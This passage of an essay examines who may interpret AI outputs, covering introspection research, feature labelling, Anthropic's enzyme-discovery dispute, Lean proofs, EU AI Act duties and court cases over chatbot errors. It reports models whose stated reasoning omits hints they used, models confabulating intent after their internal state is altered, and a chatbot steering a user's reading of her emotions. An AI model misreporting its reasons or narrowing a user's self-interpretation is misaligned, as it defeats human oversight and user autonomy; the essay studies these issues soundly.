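People can usually say what they meant without studying their own behaviour, and others seldom claim to know better. Philosophers call this first-person authority. It is much weaker when people explain what caused their behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right more often than any other. None mentioned the position of the stockings when asked for their reasons.

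Claude made a similar mistake when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues found that the network had used a different method. The model presumably learned the explanation from people's writing about addition, and learned the method separately because that method produced correct sums. This mistake doesn't show that a model can't say what it meant, since the shoppers were also wrong about causes and could surely still say what they meant by their words.

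Some experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published in October 2025, come closer to the question. He recorded the internal pattern that distinguishes text in capital letters from the same text in ordinary type, added it to a model's internal state, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model sometimes said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It said this before the pattern had affected any text it could read back, so it must have used information about its own state. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable strength and layer. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

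Lindsey also tested whether a model could tell its own words from words someone else had inserted. After a sentence about a crooked painting, he inserted the unrelated word "bread" as the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had added the internal pattern for bread to the model's state before the inserted word, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for it.

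This suggests that a model's answer about what it meant can depend on its earlier internal state, not only on rereading the conversation. It also shows that someone who alters that state can make the model say it meant a word it never chose. A person whose memory had been altered might do the same, so the possibility of error doesn't rule out first-person authority. The success rate of about 20% is a more serious problem, because the doctor couldn't trust such a source without checking. The most capable models in the study did best, so later ones may be more reliable, but this needs testing.

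Tests of stated reasons also give mixed results. In 2025 another Anthropic team added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Freedman and Toni found that LLMs named the attribute that best explained their choice 61% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on choices about software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on choices about policies when it reasoned first. The models almost never named an obviously irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, so their answers weren't arbitrary.

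Another of Freedman and Toni's results is more relevant to first-person authority. They asked the same model, in a fresh session, to rate how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. Its ratings also had a 61% success rate in picking out the attribute that best explained the choices. On this measure, having just made a choice gave a model no advantage in explaining it. We ask the patient about her sentence, rather than someone else who has read her form, because we expect her to know something the other reader doesn't.

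The doctor can still usefully ask the model who stopped the tablets, since it may find the answer by rereading the form. But she should treat its reply as a second reading of the form, which a different model might give just as well, and not as testimony about what the first reading meant.

Many models now produce intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These can look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues point out that the steps help produce the answer, because the model's later words depend on them, but may not represent the process that led to it. Users often see only a summary by a smaller model, or labels such as "planning" and "analysing" that belong to the product's interface. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

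For interpretation, this seems too strict. If the model's stated reason is that the patient wrote about her headaches, the doctor can look at the form and judge how well that supports the summary. The reason can be good even if it played no part in producing the line. But the doctor has to look, and Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a link to check them.

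### What a label settles

A researcher who looks inside the model may be able to tell how it reached the summary when asking the model doesn't reveal this. But she finds numbers there, and she has to decide what to call them. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what these texts have in common. There are too many features for people to do this by hand, so researchers often use another LLM to write the descriptions. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted, from each description alone, how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. OpenAI scored each description by how well these predictions matched the neuron's actual activity, and most descriptions scored poorly.

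A high score shows that a label describes when a neuron or feature is active, but researchers have to intervene to find out what the neuron or feature does. If a feature represents preeclampsia, suppressing it should make the model less likely to suggest asking about "visual disturbances", as it did with Claude. It should make little difference to the answer to a question about a broken wrist. Suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength shouldn't affect the suggestion about vision. If researchers add the preeclampsia feature to the model's state when the prompt describes a healthy pregnancy, the model should become more likely to mention high blood pressure. A label that repeatedly fails such tests is wrong, even if it seemed to fit the texts well.

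However, several labels may pass the same tests. "Preeclampsia" and "dangerous illness in late pregnancy" lead to the same predictions about a patient who has preeclampsia at thirty weeks. A researcher can distinguish them with a prompt about a woman who develops preeclampsia a few days after giving birth, or about a different emergency late in pregnancy. But she can then think of finer labels, such as "preeclampsia as textbooks describe it", and no finite set of tests will exclude them all. She will eventually choose one that is precise enough for her purpose. An engineer who wants to prevent false alarms may need a finer label than a doctor who wants to know roughly what the model has detected, and both labels can be correct as long as their predictions are accurate.

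An inspector's findings also concern the model's internal states, whereas the doctor asked about a line of text. Suppose a researcher finds that a feature for patients who abandon their treatment led the model to output "Stopped". If the feature is usually accurate, that is good reason to believe the patient stopped the tablets on her own, but it doesn't make the line any clearer to the nurse. If a person meant to record that a patient gave up her tablets but wrote a line that could equally mean her doctor ended them, the line would still be ambiguous. The inspector can therefore have epistemic authority about how the model produced the summary without having the standing to decide how the ward should read it.

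### Who says what a person feels

Models also describe their users' emotions. Suppose the patient tells a chatbot that she has felt flat since she left work to have her baby, and for several weeks it keeps describing this as grief for her career. *Interpretive Authority*, published by Springer Nature Communities, warns that such a description may be false, and that a fluent system that repeats and refines one interpretation can also make others harder to consider, until the user finds it easier to agree than to object. The essay defends "affective sovereignty", the principle that people must remain the ultimate interpreters of their own emotions. It also points to a gap in the European Union's AI Act, whose restrictions on emotion recognition mainly concern biometric signals such as faces and voices, and deal much less directly with emotions inferred from text. It recommends that systems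 show the basis and uncertainty of their interpretations and let users contest them, and that evaluators test whether repeated use narrows the interpretations a person considers. It offers no measurements of how often such narrowing happens.

People can misjudge their own feelings. A friend may notice that someone is jealous before she notices it herself, and a chatbot that has read weeks of the patient's messages might have good evidence that she is grieving. The principle is therefore more plausible as a claim about who has the authority to interpret a person's feelings than as a claim that she is always right about them. The patient may have good reason to consider the chatbot's output, but that doesn't give the chatbot, or the company that runs it, the standing to settle for her or for anyone else what she feels.

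## Who makes sense of scientific results produced by AI

A biologist who says what a stretch of DNA does has to show it, and anyone with better evidence can correct her. Nobody has special standing to say what DNA does, as a patient has to say what she feels. This makes it easier in science to see who does the interpreting when a machine takes part. Someone has to choose a question, find a pattern in the data, work out what the pattern means, and vouch for the result and answer for it if it is wrong. A single biologist often does all of this, so there is usually no need to ask who did which part, but when AI systems do some of the work, credit and blame depend on the answer.

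### Repeats beside an enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and its gene is in viruses that infect bacteria.

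People chose the question, at least in outline. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. The biologists therefore chose the family of enzymes and the kind of data, which are large parts of the question. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that Claude had to use its own judgment about what was interesting. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) use Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have clear goals and tests of success, and ill-structured ones, which someone must formulate before anyone can solve them. They think AI is increasingly good at the former and often falls short at the latter. "Find something interesting"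 is not a well-structured problem, since there is no test for what is interesting.

According to Anthropic, the agents found a repeating pattern in DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that one agent, while examining raw DNA, then flagged short sequences that repeated at regular intervals. It recognised that they resembled part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for people to review.

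Biologists already knew about the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that Claude's claimed contribution was recognising the wider system, which also includes the repeats and a neighbouring protein of unknown function. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

The comparison with CRISPR was a first attempt to interpret the pattern. The agent seems to have had reasons for it, since it measured the gaps before reporting the resemblance. A researcher could test whether those reasons mattered by giving the agent the same DNA with the repeats at irregular intervals. If it still made the comparison, it might just have been associating the word "repeat" with the best-known system that has repeats.

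Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists then looked at data another group had published in 2022 on a virus that infects bacteria, and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. They got small RNAs again when they put the repeats into *E. coli*. This makes the comparison with CRISPR more interesting, because in CRISPR, RNA guides an enzyme to its target. But the scientists haven't shown that the reverse transcriptase in ART is active, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system edits anything. The agent suggested an interpretation and the scientists confirmed one thing that would be true if it were right, but what the system does is still unknown.

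People also vouch for the result. Centrum.cz's *Co v éře AI vlastně znamená „objev“?* points out that people decided this candidate was worth testing, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carried out all the experiments. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Nobody outside the company had reviewed the paper when it appeared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless told the UN Security Council that the finding, which he called preliminary, "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". If ART turns out not to be one, Amodei and the scientists, rather than the agent that noticed the repeats, will be expected to correct the record.

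Ting and colleagues also distinguish generating ideas from pursuing them, by which they mean deciding which ideas to work on. They expect AI to affect pursuit most, because an idea that once took months to check may now take days. In the enzyme case, the agents made the decisions that required few resources, rejecting nearly all of the 200,000 enzymes, while people decided to commit laboratory time to ART. Ting and colleagues worry that scientists will increasingly choose work that AI makes easy. A search of this kind favours enzymes that look interesting from their DNA sequence, and could miss one that looks ordinary but behaves strangely in a cell.

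### Whether someone had already found it

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same system. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* relays a New York Times report that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and had worked with Anthropic's models for the past three years. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. He also said that his group had identified the related RNAs more than a year earlier, from the same 2022 data that Anthropic says the AI found by itself.

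Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model through its training, but he finds it more plausible that people knew more and directed the search more closely than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concludes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

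The two explanations would take credit away from Claude for different things. If the model had learned from Mestre's drafts that these repeats matter, the agent may have recalled his interpretation instead of working one out. If Anthropic's biologists had pointed the agents towards this group of viruses, the biologists would deserve some of the credit for finding the pattern, but the agent might still have recognised the repeats for itself. A third possibility is that the two groups independently found the same thing, as often happens in science. Mestre would then have found it first, but the agent would have interpreted the DNA just as much as if he had never studied it.

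More evidence could help decide between these. Anthropic could publish the full prompts and the agents' logs, which would show how much direction the agents had. Someone could also ask the same version of the model about these viruses without giving it any DNA. If it produced details that appear only in Mestre's drafts, that would be strong evidence that the drafts had reached the model. Failure to produce them would be much weaker evidence that the drafts hadn't, since a model may be influenced by a text it can't recite.

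Mestre also disagrees about what the pattern means. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says the system isn't like CRISPR at all. He classifies these enzymes as retrons, which make DNA from an RNA template, and his group named them "jumbotrons" because they occur in giant viruses. The two readings may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's comparison is mainly about how the DNA is arranged and Mestre's classification is about what the enzyme does. If he is right, the enzyme should make DNA from an RNA template, and an experiment could settle that regardless of which side thought of the reading first. Anthropic hasn't shown whether the enzyme does this, and Mestre's own results weren't published when the dispute began.

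### What a proof checker settles

Computers can check some mathematical proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof begins with a formal statement of the theorem. A small program then checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the steps. If the program accepts the proof and has no bugs, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This replaces much of a referee's work, since the referee no longer has to spend what might have been months looking for a gap in a long argument.

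But the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which has no generally accepted proof, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalises it as follows: for every number N, there are primes p and q, both greater than N, such that p − q is at most 2. This version doesn't require p and q to be different, an omission that is easy to miss. Any prime greater than N can be paired with itself, since the difference is 0, so the statement means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it.

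Requiring p and q to be different may not be enough. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it gives 0 if the true answer is negative, so 11 − 101 is 0. If p and q are natural numbers, any smaller prime paired with any larger one still satisfies the condition. A reader would have to know this convention to see the error. The correct statement is that for every N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime.

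A mathematician who reads a model's Lean proof does not have to check the steps, but she still has to interpret the statement. This is usually much less work, because a statement is shorter than its proof. But in an advanced subject, the statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them could make the theorem easier to prove than intended. A second model could compare the formal statement with the informal one, but its report would also need checking unless it had a good record on statements of that kind.

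Passing the checker also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or worth having, or why it is true. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that successful verification does not itself establish that any person understands. They cite several winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who warn that using mathematical problems as a benchmark for AI can put producing solutions ahead of human understanding. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called for a vision of science that "centers human understanding".

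This worry is older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but the cases don't do much to explain why four colours are enough. Someone who knows only that Lean has verified a proof is in a similar position to the boy who hears from the fire chief why his house burned down. She has excellent grounds for believing the theorem but hasn't yet seen what makes it true.

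She may be able to find out by reading the proof, however, since some machine-written proofs may be illuminating. But reading them all would take too long for one person. If each manuscript took an expert a week, all 722 would take almost fourteen years. Zhu and colleagues point out that no single person needs to understand everything. In their view, a community understands a subject if its members understand different parts of it, can find others with the expertise they lack, and can examine their disagreements. Publishing a collection of manuscripts isn't enough to give mathematicians this shared understanding. Some of them must read the results closely enough to explain them to others, and they had hardly had time to begin when the collection appeared.

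### When the engineering works but the result doesn't

Most research can't be checked by a program the way Lean checks proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers about AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out similarly.

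Two questions are too few to show how often this happens. The people who judged the results had also worked on the same questions, and someone who has already found one answer may be hard on a different one. Still, the study distinguishes between whether a program runs without errors and whether the numbers it produces are a good answer to the question asked, a difference that a successful run can hide. Deciding whether the numbers answer the question is part of working out what they mean. In these two cases the original authors decided, and they disagreed with the agents' conclusions.

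### Understanding through a model nobody understands

Even if a result is right, scientists may wonder whether they can learn anything about the world from a system whose workings they can't follow. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that they can. In her view, the usual limit on understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity.

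One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or something harmless. Doctors have much independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so they can learn something about melanoma from the network's success, even if they can't trace its calculations. Another network, which may be equally opaque, classified people as gay or straight from photographs of their faces, but it lacks a well-supported link to its subject. No comparable evidence connected the shape of a face to sexual orientation, and the network could have been relying on grooming or on how people pose.

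Sullivan's account fits the enzyme case well. Nobody knows in detail how Claude recognised the repeats, but this hardly matters, because the repeats are in the DNA and any biologist can count them. Biologists still lack evidence about what the repeats do, and a complete account of Claude's circuits wouldn't supply it. Opacity matters more when a model's output is the only evidence for a claim. If an agent had reported that an enzyme was "probably important" and nobody could find anything unusual about it, the biologists would want to know what led to the report.

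Good evidence for the link doesn't guarantee understanding, though. Zhu and colleagues, drawing on Sullivan, distinguish whether evidence supports an explanation from whether people grasp it. A biologist could have excellent evidence that a model predicts which viruses carry ART and still not know why they carry it.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that scientists in this position may not notice. They describe several illusions of understanding that AI tools can encourage. When a tool predicts a phenomenon well, scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand it. They may also think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test. Anthropic's search could encourage the second illusion, since "we examined 200,000 enzymes" sounds like a complete survey, although the agents examined only sequences.

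They warn about what could happen but don't measure how often it does. Experiments on learning give the warning some support. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a carefully structured AI tutor improved learning. So the effect depends on how people use the tool, and the participants weren't scientists working on their own research. But both studies took the tool away to see what people could do, and the same test would suit scientists. A biologist who understands ART should be able to predict, without asking Claude, what would happen if someone deleted half the repeats. At present no one can predict this with much confidence, so anyone who feels that she understands the system is probably mistaken.

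Sullivan and her critics can both be right, because she describes what it takes to learn about the world from an opaque model, while Messeri and Crockett describe how easily people could believe they had learned something when they hadn't.

### Whether understanding the universe is a human project

Ting and colleagues go further and conclude that understanding the universe is "a distinctly human project", even when people have non-human collaborators. They are writing about astronomy, where the equations are often already known. Astronomers know the forces that act within galaxies and can run simulations that closely reproduce what telescopes show. But to understand how galaxies evolve, they also have to grasp which paths lead to which structures, and which features matter and why.

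Ting and colleagues favour an account on which someone who understands a system can describe its features, communicate them so that others can reconstruct them in their minds, and control the system where possible. Understanding is then a matter of making the world intelligible to "communities of inquirers". If only people can belong to such communities, understanding is a human project. But that conclusion follows from the definition, and is not evidence of how well AI systems can describe, communicate or control.

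If a machine could be an inquirer, the claim would be a prediction about what machines will fail to do, and it would need evidence. Ting and colleagues think that current language models struggle to identify what makes a scientific explanation compelling or which connections would advance a field, but they admit that this may be only a technical limitation. They also recommend the notion of "pragmatic understanding", which is skill in using one's knowledge, tools and standards to achieve scientific aims reliably. This definition doesn't mention human beings. An agent that can pick a promising enzyme out of 200,000 may have a little of this skill, although one success doesn't show that it is reliable.

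Zhu and colleagues make a better argument for a related claim. They hold that understanding can be valuable because it belongs to the person who has it, so a discovery by an AI system doesn't by itself give anyone else that understanding. If a model understood the evolution of galaxies perfectly but no astronomer could follow its explanations, people would still lack the understanding they built telescopes to gain. This argument is about what people want from science, so one can accept it without denying that the model understands.

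How much it matters that people understand a result depends on the science. A patient who needs gene therapy wants it to work, and may not mind if nobody can explain why it does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Astronomy produces far fewer results with practical uses like these, so an account of the galaxies that no person could understand would be worth much less to astronomers.

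## How law and professional rules assign the reading of outputs

A customer may buy a plane ticket because of what an airline's chatbot wrote about refunds. If the answer was wrong, a court has to decide whether he could reasonably rely on it and who should pay for the mistake. The court can decide both without settling whether the chatbot understood what it wrote. Legislators avoid that question too, mostly by requiring some people to interpret a system's outputs properly and others to make this possible.

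### Duties to interpret in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for decisions about jobs, credit or asylum, listed in Annex III, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

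According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the manufacturer must make the system transparent enough for the hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, what might reduce that accuracy and, where applicable, how to interpret the output.

This works well for scores. Suppose a system gives the pregnant patient a preeclampsia score of 0.7, and the instructions explain that about 70 in every 100 test patients with that score had the disease. A doctor who takes 0.7 as a measure of the disease's severity has misread it. The manufacturer can settle what the score means because it designed the scale, but it can't settle the meaning of a summary like "Stopped blood-pressure tablets (headaches)" in the same way.

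The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in a way that enables them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
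- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't define a correct interpretation. It also treats interpreting an output and overriding it as separate abilities. This seems right, because a doctor can accept the manufacturer's interpretation of a score and still decide not to act on it if she has seen something that wasn't in the system's input.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. How much the second check helps depends on whether the two people make independent mistakes. Suppose each person would confirm one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But if they are both misled by the same resemblance,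 the second check may add almost nothing.

### When the duties begin

These duties don't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. A diagnostic system sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical use may not be subject to these duties, even if doctors use it every day.

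The rules for high-risk systems will also exempt any system that a provider puts on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank could therefore spend years using a credit-scoring system that was put on the market in November 2027 without anyone having to make its scores interpretable.

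The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force, which required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support this knowledge, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 14 still relies on overseers who can interpret outputs correctly, so the two provisions are rather poorly matched.

### An explanation for the person affected

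According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask a deployer to explain some decisions it made using the output of an AI system. They have this right if the system is listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

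Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after a system scores her at 420 out of 1,000. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the bank would have to tell her how it used the score, for instance whether it refuses everyone below 450 or whether a clerk weighed the score against her income. The article doesn't clearly require the bank to explain why she scored 420. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would seem to require more, because if the system counted her two recent changes of address against her, she can't object unless someone tells her.

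The right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Diagnostic medical devices are generally classed as high-risk under product rules instead, so a patient disputing a diagnosis usually couldn't rely on it. The right also applies only where no other EU law already provides it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect, because the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right. But the GDPR's rules mainly concern decisions made solely by automated means, whereas Article 86 can also cover decisions a clerk makes based on a score.

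In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender can't avoid the GDPR's rules just by having a clerk sign the refusal if, in practice, the score determines the outcome.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the Act's timetable, shows that the Omnibus postponed only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and the exemption for older systems may cover most systems now in use. A bank could therefore plausibly argue that it does not have to give an explanation before December 2027.

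### A refund that the chatbot got wrong

Courts have to decide disputes about AI outputs even when the rules aren't ready. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but the answer also linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

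In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

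Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or how they could know which part to trust. He therefore judged the chatbot's answer by how a customer could reasonably take it. He didn't need to ask what the chatbot meant, or whether anyone at Air Canada had meant to offer refunds after travel.

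The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development of earlier law, which dealt mainly with tools that people had programmed in advance. It may be an even smaller step, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the reasoning would have been the same if a programmer had written the wrong answer by hand. The reasoning is therefore easy to apply to LLMs, but nothing in it is specific to them.

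### A false summary and its reader

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit against an official called Ferguson. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the group and embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason dismissed the claim without a trial.

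One of her grounds was about how to read the output. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a defamation claim in Georgia requires a statement that people could reasonably understand "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes. Within an hour and a half he had established that the summary was false.

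The judge also relied on warnings. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI had repeatedly told users that outputs could be wrong. The output Riehl received also included warnings that ChatGPT couldn't open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the group filed the suit.

Walters had objected to this use of warnings in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The comparison works for general disclaimers. A warning on every output doesn't help a reader find the false ones, and a company that could escape liability by adding one would have little reason to do anything else about them. The comparison is less convincing for the warnings specific to Riehl's request, because a listener has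 a particular reason not to believe a gossip who admits she hasn't read the letter she is describing.

The ruling concerned one experienced reader, so it doesn't establish that nobody can reasonably believe a chatbot. The ABA Journal reports that the judge also found neither negligence nor actual malice, which in American law means publishing something while knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is. She also found that Walters couldn't recover damages. OpenAI would therefore have won even if Riehl had believed the chatbot's output.

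The two cases had different outcomes partly because the readers were in different positions. Moffatt was asking an airline about its own policy, on its own website, and had no reason to expect a mistake. Riehl was asking a general chatbot about a document it couldn't open. A hospital that gives nurses AI summaries seems to be in a position closer to Air Canada's. A disclaimer at the bottom that AI can make mistakes shouldn't count for much if the nurses have ten minutes to cover a whole ward and the hospital expects them to rely on the summaries.

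### Whether an output is speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether an output is speech. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which asked the court to dismiss her claims. It argued, among other things, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the outputs.

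In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on this ground. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the outputs were speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether any person with free-speech rights makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful.

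The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil-liberties group, wanted an appeals court to consider the question immediately. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argued that the judge had taken an "unduly narrow and dismissive approach" and had been wrong to rely on Barrett. It also warned that the first cases about a new technology for speech have long-lasting effects. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, which left the question open.

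The dispute resembles the one between critics who look for a text's meaning in its author and those who look to its readers. Barrett asks whether a person chose to express something, which is a question about authors. A right to receive speech belongs to readers, who may have reasons to want a text that nobody meant. But a reader's interest can't be enough by itself, because people also want thermometer readings, and nobody thinks those are protected for that reason. Anyone who uses readers' rights to defend protecting outputs still has to explain how a conversation with a chatbot differs from a temperature reading. The most promising answer is that people use the conversation as they use a novel or a letter, to consider ideas and imagine other lives.

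One AI company has argued that its outputs are protected speech, and another that no reasonable reader would take an output as fact. These positions are consistent. A novel, for example, is speech but doesn't report facts about its characters. The positions would conflict only if a company sold its model as a source of reliable information and then, when sued, described the outputs as a kind of fiction.

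### Lawyers who sign and judges who ask

Lawyers have a simpler rule, that whoever signs a document is responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Under rules like these, the lawyer doesn't have to be the first to interpret a case, but if she presents the model's reading to a court, she adopts it as her own.

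A judge who asks a model what a word means is looking for evidence rather than checking a document. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden, and a child was hurt on it. The landscaper's insurance covered "landscaping", but the insurer said this didn't include trampolines. A federal appeals court ruled for the insurer, largely because the landscaper had said in his application that he didn't install recreational equipment.

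Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately to suggest that judges might consult LLMs alongside dictionaries. American courts often give words in contracts and statutes their ordinary meaning, and usually look for it in dictionaries. Newsom thought LLMs might help because ordinary meaning depends on how people use words, and LLMs are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing. He had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and it answered yes. He didn't propose letting a model decide a case, and he acknowledged that models can produce false statements, that their training data includes little from people who seldom write online, and that lawyers might look for a model that gives the answer they want.

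Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he considered whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. He asked three models the same question about the phrase, ten times each. The answers varied in wording but largely agreed in substance.

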